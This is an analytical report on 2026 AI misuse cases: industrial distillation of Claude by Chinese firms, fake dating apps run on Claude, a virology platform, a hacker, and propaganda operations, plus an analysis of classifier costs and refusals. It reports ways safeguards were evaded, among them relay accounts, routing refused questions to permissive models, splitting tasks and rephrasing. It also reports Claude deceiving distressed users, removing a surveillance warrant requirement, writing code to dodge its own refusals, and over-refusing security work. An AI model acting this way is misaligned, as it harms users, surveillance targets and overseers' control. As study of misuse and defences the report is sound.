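In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table shows the numbers of exchanges Anthropic reported.

| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
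| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Banning such a company doesn't stop it, because it doesn't need an account. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own relay service through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations.

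Some of the companies also used Claude to serve their own customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model, and showed them Claude's answers. A user whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese military uploaded surveillance footage of one person to what seemed to be Kimi, and the request went to an American company.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports the American export controls meant to hold them back. Outsiders can't check its counts, but other American developers have made similar accusations. TechInformed reports that OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was using third-party services to hide where its requests came from. It also reports that Google had disrupted attempts to copy Gemini.

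### Did the bans work?

DeepSeek and Moonshot were more active in the summer than in the campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February. In two weeks in July, DeepSeek generated about 80 times as many exchanges as in its entire earlier campaign. Anthropic may have become better at detecting such activity, but its public accusation didn't stop either company.

According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *28.8 Million Conversations, 25,000 Fake Accounts*, Anthropic told senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The total for May to July was 151 million, so the first count left out at least 122 million exchanges. If they all came after 5 June, the rate rose to about 2.2 million a day, more than three times as high. Otherwise, Anthropic missed much of the campaign while preparing its complaint.

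Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, but Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Some of its accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that rival companies were buying from the same relay operators. The move to replacement accounts resembles the problem with Beijing Tengze, whose owner had other advertising companies, but relay operators have the replacements ready before a ban. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

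Even a short ban on a scammer prevents some harm because he loses income while he is offline, but a company that distils a model keeps whatever it collected before it was blocked. If Anthropic had blocked 99 per cent of Alibaba's exchanges, the remaining 1.5 million would still have been 300 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers used. Those researchers chose their examples carefully, and training a leading model takes far more examples, but Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

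The companies do need fresh material, however. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that abilities gained this way may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A developer that protects each new model better than the last could therefore gain an advantage, even though it can't take back what others have already copied.

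### The one case that involved Fable

Fable is the strongest class of Anthropic model that the general public can use, and the related Mythos models have been open only to selected customers. In the September report, Anthropic found only one case of misuse that involved either class, a distillation campaign by Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems, but Fable has stronger safeguards on this subject than Anthropic's other models, and they made the answers much less useful. Zhipu gave up and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, because its staff judged that those had weaker safeguards.

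Closing accounts had not stopped such companies, but Anthropic's safeguards made a new account less valuable to Zhipu, and that ended its attempt on Fable. Anthropic applied the same idea when it had Claude summarise its reasoning before answering, because the full reasoning is the most valuable training material. Honest customers also lose the full reasoning, which some would like to read when checking an answer.

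Zhipu was also displaced, like the scammers Meta blocked in Taiwan. Zhipu moved partly to another developer, which Anthropic can't prevent, and partly to an older model that Anthropic still sold. Safeguards on the newest model protect its abilities, but a company has little reason to work around them if an older model can do what it wants.

### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider this copying, known as distillation, the core of how these companies develop AI.

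The advisory doesn't entirely match Anthropic's account. The agencies said Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, but the only Fable case Anthropic describes is Zhipu's. Both could be right if Moonshot obtained the data in a way Anthropic didn't count, for example by buying transcripts from a reseller.

Among other measures, the agencies recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Like Meta's penalty bid, this punishes suspects without banning them. It would make stolen training data less reliable, and a distiller who didn't notice would have no reason to open new accounts. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know.

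Secrecy also changes the company's incentives. A wrongly banned customer complains, appeals or tells other people, which hurts the company. A customer who unknowingly receives worse answers does none of these things, so the company loses almost nothing by penalizing them wrongly. Under the formula for a ban threshold, it would therefore punish on slight suspicion. It would also never learn from appeals how often it was wrong. If developers adopt this method, they should use it only when they are nearly as certain as they would need to be for a ban.

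### The other side

Distillation is a common technique, and the agencies called it legitimate and useful. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), a research group in Washington, notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. AsiaOne reports that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic requires permission to train a competing system.

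Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The same month, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development.

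People also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The counts of exchanges can't settle this, because they measure how much a company collected but not how much that improved its models.

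Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and done on an industrial scale. It argues that a copied model gains dangerous abilities without the safeguards that limit them in the original. That is a real concern, though a laboratory could also build such a model by other means, so copying does harm by saving it time and money. The accusation of fraud doesn't depend on that argument. Opening accounts with false identities and stolen cards is wrong whatever the customer does with the answers, and the relays harm cardholders and the companies whose access keys they steal.

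Stolen keys also complicate punishment, because a relay's requests appear to come from the company whose key it uses. If the developer closes that company's account, it punishes the victim, much as Meta would have done by permanently banning the Canadian recruiter whose Facebook account a scammer had taken over. Cancelling the key and warning the company would stop the relay without punishing the victim.

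### How developers connect the accounts

Many of the accounts in these campaigns would look ordinary individually. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests came through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or about six a day per account. Plenty of honest customers send more than that, so any per-account volume limit low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would catch those customers too.

Developers therefore look for similarities between accounts. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods, sent requests at coordinated times and followed identical patterns. It also looks for many accounts sending very similar requests about the same narrow skill. Request metadata let Anthropic trace some accounts to particular researchers. Other companies had seen the same customers on their own platforms.

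Several weak similarities between accounts can add up to strong evidence that they are linked, but the same evidence is weaker on a larger service. Suppose two honest accounts have a one-in-100 chance of sharing a network, a one-in-1,000 chance of sending nearly the same request, and a one-in-1,000 chance of working at the same times. If these are independent, the chance that all three match is one in 100 million. But a service with a million customers has about 500 billion pairs of accounts, so about 5,000 honest pairs would match by chance.

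Large groups of matching accounts are much better evidence than matching pairs, because hundreds of accounts are very unlikely to match by accident. They may still match for an innocent reason. Thirty students in a classroom share a network, start at the same time and send the question their teacher set, and forty employees may share a company card. Closing a whole group by mistake harms all of its members, so a developer should have a person review the group first. This is practical because one decision can cover thousands of accounts.

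Anthropic says it now tries to identify the organisation behind a network before acting, instead of banning relay accounts one by one. This lets it close more of the network at once, but the relay may keep working in the meantime. It also requires some account holders to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. Honest customers can pass this check, but a relay operator needs a real person for every account he wants to keep.

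### Who enforces the rules at the cloud companies

Anthropic and OpenAI also sell access to their models through authorised resellers. These include large cloud companies and aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one connection. Anthropic found that relay networks spread their requests across cloud platforms as well as its own service. The American agencies said that Chinese companies switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one, and that some aggregators remove the details that would identify a user.

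These resellers stand between the developer and the customer, as Meta's top-tier agencies stand between Meta and advertisers. The cloud company signs up the customer and collects the payment, so it can more easily check who the customer is. But the developer knows more about what distillation looks like, and a cloud company that sees only its own share of a campaign may notice nothing unusual.

Cooperation can solve part of this. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft, its cloud partner, after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with cloud providers and other developers, and the agencies want companies to compare activity across developers,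 cloud platforms and aggregators. The companies would also have to share information about honest customers, at least until they could tell them apart from the others.

A cloud company has less to gain from strict enforcement than the developer does, because it earns money from each sale while the developer suffers most of the damage if the customer copies the model. Google is a partial exception, because it sells access to Claude but also has its own model, Gemini, to protect. Meta's resellers had the same conflict of interest, and at least the smaller agencies that Horwitz tested cared little whether their customers were honest.

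Developers might also hesitate to punish a large partner. Meta could have dropped one of its 11 top resellers and let the other ten compete for the business. Anthropic can't credibly threaten to leave its partners, because it sells through only a few big cloud companies and depends on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing power. Nothing suggests that it has been lenient with any of these companies. But people have abused the privileges it gives trusted customers, as they did with Meta's protected accounts. Anthropic found that distillers most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three.

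Anthropic has published the number of exchanges for each laboratory, but not for each cloud company or aggregator they came through. Rob Leathern wanted Meta to measure how often each partner's advertisements broke the rules. Measuring distillation the same way, as a share of each partner's sales, would show whether Anthropic's authorised resellers keep distillers out better than its own sign-up page does.

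## Criminal and state operations stopped by Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike distillers, the scammers, hackers and propagandists who use Claude or ChatGPT mostly hurt strangers, as scam advertisers do. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on some of the operations they have shut down. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which gives its latest figures on distillation, also describes fraud, computer break-ins and dangerous research that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

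### A network of fake dating apps

An app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans and advertised the members as real people. Anthropic found that about three-quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters chatted with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 for each person. Users had a limited number of messages and paid to get more.

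The other profiles belonged to gig workers, who did what Claude couldn't, such as making video calls and following users back on social media. Another developer's model suggested replies for them. The studio's software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

Claude rarely refused, and it stayed in character in practically all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that the studio had promised its users that they would be talking to real people. In a few cases Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but it still answered in character.

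The studio told the lie in its advertising, so Anthropic could have read every message without seeing it. Meta has a similar problem with investment scams that move to private chats. The studio also used a form of cloaking against Apple and Google, with a screen that its apps displayed only during app store review.

Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the studio or when the scheme began. Most of the accounts came through Chinese reseller networks, which the company often detects by looking for account abuse, regardless of message content. It banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees, and gave details to Apple, Google and the developers of the other models. It has not reported whether the apps closed.

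### A research platform that returned within days

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request to help write a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help in designing vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, though they planned to work at a military institute. Anthropic does not claim they meant harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

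The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic investigated anyway. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service that keeps no record of customers' messages. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model.

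Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed governments and the other affected AI developers. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists kept reaching Claude through Anthropic's partners. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models first. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

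The chikungunya research continued too. Claude helped edit the researchers' write-ups, which emphasised functions the altered virus had lost rather than any it had gained. Anthropic was still banning connected accounts when it published its report in September, at least three months after the first ban.

### A hacker who used other people's accounts

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker with political motives attacked European parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacker collected access keys that other companies had exposed by mistake and used them to run the whole campaign for a month. Switching between keys mixed the hacker's requests with those of the keys' real owners.

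Claude helped write and test the software for the break-ins, and it managed other AI agents that looked for weaknesses. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the hacker got inside at least 14 of them. The hacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, and some of them included people's political opinions. The hacker then built a hidden website where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

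Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case and doesn't explain how it noticed the hacker. It stopped the activity, but that could not undo the theft or publication of the data. The hacker also had no account of their own for Anthropic to ban, because the keys belonged to customers whose only mistake was leaving them exposed.

Claude refuses more often when a request is openly malicious. It turned down nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian who was building malware and fake login pages. The safeguards worked less well when the same person split the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions.

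### Propaganda from Russia and Iran

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one in Russia and one in Iran. Both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get round OpenAI's regional blocks.

The Russian group ran a self-styled research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes its main aim as damaging Ukraine's reputation in the region. The group used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of its false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. It also tricked schools into holding events that it could use as propaganda against Ukraine,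 according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*.

The group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see the group use its models for campaign material. OpenAI still put the operation in the fifth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to measure how far a campaign spreads. It was the first operation OpenAI had stopped in that category. A filter that looked only for propaganda would have found little in these accounts, because most of the messages were office work.

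The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The group used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches. Its AI-written comments on social media drew few views or replies. The articles that OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, although the group may not have used ChatGPT from the start.

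OpenAI said both campaigns closely resembled campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. If so, the bans probably slowed the groups but did not take away their main assets. The Russian group still had its institute, unless exposure had ruined it, and the Iranian group still had editors who had published its writers.

### What the developer sees and who complains

A developer can learn things about a campaign that a social network can't. The Russian group used ChatGPT to write reports on its own activities, and Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these gave information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The group may have exaggerated, since people writing to their superiors have a reason to do so.

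The developer can also refuse to help before anything happens, while an advertising platform can only decline to show an advertisement that already exists. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But people often try again in milder words. One user asked Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. When Claude refused, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

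The developer knows much less about what happens after the model has answered. Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer observe an influence operation once the operation goes live. It then depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

Victims rarely help find these operations because they don't know which model was used. Of the nine influence operations in its September report, Anthropic found seven through its own detection or investigations, one through a tip from researchers who study Russia's Wagner Group, and one through a tip from OpenAI. None came from a person the operation had deceived. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, lists detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, but not complaints from the public.

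The dating apps are a partial exception. Their users may well have complained to the studio, Apple or Google, but Anthropic would have heard only if one of them had passed the complaint on. Meta mishandled 96 per cent of the valid complaints it received directly, so the lack of direct complaints is less of a loss to AI developers than one might expect. Outsiders do, however, lose the easiest way to show that a company ignored a warning. The Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter could prove that she had reported her hijacked account, but a victim of a phishing email written with Claude has no such report to point to.

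### One account and 25 million phones

Scam ads do most of their damage through volume, so it makes sense to judge Meta by the share of ads users see that are scams. That measure works badly for AI misuse, because a single account can do enormous damage.

Anthropic describes a subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, who used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can produce a dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed the warrant requirement at the subscriber's request. The subscriber's account was one of 11.4 million that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, but the ban had no effect on the platform, which was already running on the intelligence service's own computers.

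Random audits, which would work well for advertisements, would almost never find such a person. If Anthropic has about 40 million customers, as Sacra's figures suggest, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would have a one-in-4,000 chance of including the consultant. The total number of bans is also a poor guide to these cases. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone, while its study of hacking examined 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

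The formula for a ban threshold also becomes impractical when one missed violator can do so much harm. If a developer thinks that missing such a person is as bad as 1,000 wrongful bans, then under the formula it should ban anyone with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a violator. Of every 1,000 people at that threshold, about 999 would be innocent. No company could run a service that way, so it needs a response that does less harm to innocent customers than a ban, such as Anthropic's investigation of the chikungunya request. An investigation takes away some of an honest customer's privacy but leaves the account open.

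Investigating these operations also takes skilled staff, which limits how many a developer can pursue. OpenAI (2025) says that it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with a model, which takes much longer than checking one message.

### Where refused and banned users go

A user whom Claude refuses can switch to another model, just as a scammer blocked in Taiwan could move his advertisements to another country. The developers' reports contain evidence that some users switch.

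| Operation | Other models it used | Was a ban or refusal the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Virology platform | A competitor's model, later several more permissive ones | Yes, Claude's refusals |
| Zhipu's distillation of Claude Fable | An older Claude model and another American developer's | Yes, Fable's safeguards |
| "Stop News", Russian propaganda about Africa and Britain | Other companies' video tools | Unclear, though OpenAI had banned it a year earlier |
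| Kenyan political posts | Both ChatGPT and Claude | Unclear, though OpenAI had noticed repeat offenders |
| Fake dating apps | Other developers' models for images and short replies | No, each model had its own job |
| Malian surveillance platform | Models on the intelligence service's own computers | No sign of it |
| Chinese software for planning attacks on air defences | A model on the user's own network | No sign of it |

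Only two of these seven cases clearly show a refusal or safeguard driving someone to another model. The other five show that serious misusers often have several models available already, a point that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also makes about a Chinese influence operator. This may matter more, because these people can change models with little effort.

The last two cases involve models the users ran on their own equipment. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't ban them or see what they do with it. Neither case shows how well the local model performed, but both users still wanted Claude for software engineering, which suggests the local models were worse at it.

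A refusal therefore sets a person back only by the difference between the best model and the next best one available. Suppose a task takes a person ten weeks alone, four weeks with a model that anyone can download and two weeks with Claude. If Claude refuses, the person loses two weeks rather than eight, because they can use the downloadable model instead. As downloadable models improve, the same refusal achieves less, unless the newest models improve just as quickly.

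Even so, sending someone to a weaker model can be useful. Anthropic's classifiers blocked dangerous virus research on its stronger models, so a scientist planning bird flu experiments used two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, the scientist got help that Anthropic considers mainly clerical. Anthropic is judging its own product here, but its assessment fits the limits of those models.

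Some users also return to the same developer after a ban. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian marketing operation that OpenAI first exposed in October 2024 and had to ban again a year later. It had moved from images to short videos, some of which used an AI-generated newsreader from another, unidentified service. Its return achieved little, as its main account on X had 172 followers and none of its posts had more than four reposts. A banned operation's return may therefore do little harm if the operation was ineffective to begin with.

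### Which cases become public

These reports cover only people whom a developer caught. Those it missed may be very different, and are probably more careful. The Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly mentioned their locations, employers and jobs in conversation. The Russians in Latin America sent their internal reports through ChatGPT. Anthropic observes, about biology, that open malice is often a sign of low sophistication. A description of misuse based on such people will make misusers look more careless than they are.

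The results also depend on where the developer looks. All six of Anthropic's weapons cases involved people in China, Russia or Yemen. Users in China and Russia break Anthropic's regional rules by signing in, so the company has a reason to investigate them before it knows what they are doing. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The report mentions no similar search for institutions in friendly countries, so it doesn't show that weapons engineers elsewhere misuse Anthropic's models less.

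The company then chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. That is reasonable for a warning to other developers, but it makes the report's seven subject areas a poor basis for estimating how common each kind of misuse is. The report has only one case of ordinary fraud, which made up most of the trouble at Meta, and nine cases in its influence section.

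Anthropic also had commercial reasons to publish. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Anthropic filed its application about six weeks later. A report like this suggests that the product is powerful and that the company controls it. The National (2026) quoted a critic on X who complained that the mass media repeat claims by Anthropic that nobody can verify.

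Some of what Anthropic reports is believable because it embarrasses the company. Anthropic didn't have to reveal that Claude had written code to help a banned operator avoid Claude's own refusals. It also didn't have to reveal that Claude had refused to write a report for Chinese police and then, after another prompt, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Such admissions are better evidence than a statement that safeguards work. Anthropic's statement that it found almost no misuse of Fable and Mythos is weaker evidence, because strong safeguards and poor detection would produce the same result.

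Outsiders can check some of the companies' claims. In August 2026, OpenAI accused a group of Russian users of supporting a think tank called the International Burke Institute. Fortune (2026) contacted a supposed author, who had not known that the institute's website used her name. The site also listed experts who had died before the institute was founded. Archived copies showed that the site had published nothing before October 2025. The institute rejected the accusation, but the evidence supports OpenAI.

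Outsiders can also correct a developer's assessment. OpenAI had put "Stop News" in the third category of the Breakout Scale because British websites seemed to have partnerships with the operation. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers showed that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to add their material without permission. OpenAI then lowered its rating to the second category. Outsiders can check propaganda more easily than a break-in or a grant application, because propaganda has to appear in public to work.

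### What developers tell each other

Both companies share information with governments and other companies, but they decide what to share. OpenAI told the relevant authorities about the Russian and Iranian groups. Anthropic shares intelligence "where appropriate" and publishes some technical details, such as web addresses, that other companies can search for.

Shared information has helped Anthropic find misuse in at least two cases. A warning from OpenAI about people who kept returning to ChatGPT led Anthropic to the Kenyan who was writing batches of 50 posts to look like spontaneous support for the government. The Wagner researchers' tip led it to an account that produced pro-Russian content for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic linked that account to Politology, an organisation that inherited some of Wagner's influence work. OpenAI's evidence suggested that Politology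 was also connected to the fake institute in Latin America. Politology may therefore have used both companies' models on two continents, with each company seeing only part of its work.

Anthropic told other developers and governments about the virology platform in May, but the operator was back within days and went on sending biology questions to more permissive models. Either the warning didn't reach the developers of those models, or they didn't act on it, or the operator evaded them too. Anthropic rarely reports what recipients did with the information it shared, so outsiders can't tell which is the usual outcome. The companies could publish how many warnings they sent, how many led to a ban and how many of the banned users reappeared within three months.

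After Meta and OpenAI published reports on "Stop News", VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell drastically, evidently because the operators had learned that the images gave them away. A developer that publishes its findings helps its competitors recognise an operation, but also shows the operators what to change.

Developers could use shared records to estimate how much they all miss, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose Anthropic finds *n*<sub>1</sub> operations in a year, OpenAI finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* of them appear on both lists. If each company searches independently, and every operation uses both companies' models and is equally easy to find, then the total number is about

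$$N = \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}$$

If Anthropic finds 100 operations, OpenAI finds 80 and 20 are the same, then OpenAI has found a fifth of Anthropic's list. Its 80 are therefore about a fifth of all operations, which puts the total at about 400. Together the companies have found 160, and about 240 are still running. They would have to compare their lists before exchanging tips, because a tip would put the same operation on both lists. Even then, the estimate would probably be too low, because careless operators are more likely to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither.

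## Filters and identity checks for sensitive AI work

A banned customer can come back with a new account, but a filter that checks every message treats the new account like the old one. Anthropic's filters stopped the chikungunya grant application and made Zhipu give up on Claude Fable, but they also stop honest scientists and security staff.

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems before a criminal does, and the questions testers ask an AI model look like a criminal's. Biologists have the same problem when they study toxins for medical purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic parts of snake venom. AI developers call such work dual-use and filter it by default, then relax the filter for customers with verified access.

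### The cost of checking every message

An advertising platform can take a day to review an advertisement, but a request classifier has to judge a message while the user waits. To build its classifier, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules let Claude help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Software writes example conversations based on the rules, and the classifier learns from them.

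According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick Claude from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but they raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and Claude refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so running those classifiers on all its traffic would have cost about $570 million. The new design adds about 1 per cent to computing costs, which would have been about $24 million.

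The saving comes from checking in two stages. If a quick check costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per message, a thorough check costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the quick check passes on a share *e* of messages, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a quick check that used a third as much compute as the thorough one and passed about a tenth of messages on to it. If the thorough check uses 1 unit of compute per message, the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. They then replaced the quick check with a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reads numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. The probe passed on 5.5 per cent of traffic, cutting the average to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure.

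| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 per cent |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 per cent |
| A quick filter, then a thorough one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 per cent |
| A probe, then the probe and a thorough filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 per cent |

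The final design costs the least to run and is apparently the hardest to beat, but it refuses more than the two designs before it. Anthropic advertises an 87 per cent fall in refusals from the original rate of 0.38 per cent, but the fall is only about a third from the 0.073 per cent that the researchers measured for the older design.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight questions. If the new design were no better than the older one, we would expect them to have found about four such weaknesses, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. With a lot of effort, expert testers outside the paid programme did find general methods for beating the two-filter design.

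A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is 50 refusals in every 100,000 messages. If one message in 100,000 were dangerous and the filter caught all the dangerous ones, 49 of every 50 refusals would be mistakes.

### The safety margin

Those figures come from filters on a narrow subject. Anthropic used much broader filters when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, deliberately blocking almost all questions about biology. A weaker Opus model answered the blocked questions. Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to honest users.

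The 5 per cent figure is also a share of sessions, not messages. A filter that stops one message in 2,000 would interrupt about 5 per cent of sessions if each had 100 messages. The average also does not show whether everyone loses an answer now and then or one user in 20 can hardly work.

Anthropic blocks some requests that are almost certainly harmless because they are close to dangerous ones, a practice it calls a safety margin. For Fable 5, it set a wider margin for cybersecurity than it had for earlier models, which blocked more harmless requests but missed fewer dangerous ones.

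The same formula explains both Meta's ban threshold, which treats one wrongful ban as equal to 19 missed scammers, and Anthropic's margin, which treats a miss as worse than a false alarm. Helping someone build a biological weapon could be catastrophic, while a biologist whose request is wrongly blocked keeps her account and still gets an answer from a good model. If Anthropic thought a missed weapons request was a million times as bad as a needless reroute, it should reroute any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being for a weapon, which would include a great deal of ordinary biology.

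Some users immediately complained that the safeguards were too broad. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying, "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related." She wrote that it even refused to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, said that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology and chemistry. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* covered warnings from other experts that the safeguards might be too weak.

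By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology reroutes by about 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then announced about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop came from a rule change that now lets Fable look for weaknesses in software, though not write code to exploit them.

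Fable 5.1 still passes requests for penetration testing and professional life sciences research to the Opus models. Because Anthropic intends to block these requests, the people who make them need permission rather than a more accurate filter.

### The usage policy of November 2026

Anthropic's revised usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy now has one set of rules for everyone, another for high-risk uses such as medical advice and credit decisions, and guidelines for products such as chatbots. Anthropic added warnings and limits to its previous penalties of throttling, suspension and termination. It also tells customers they can apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

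Anthropic bans breaking into computer systems without permission. It allows security research on systems that the customer owns, has the owner's permission to test, or may test under a program that invites outsiders to report flaws. A customer can prove any of these conditions with a document.

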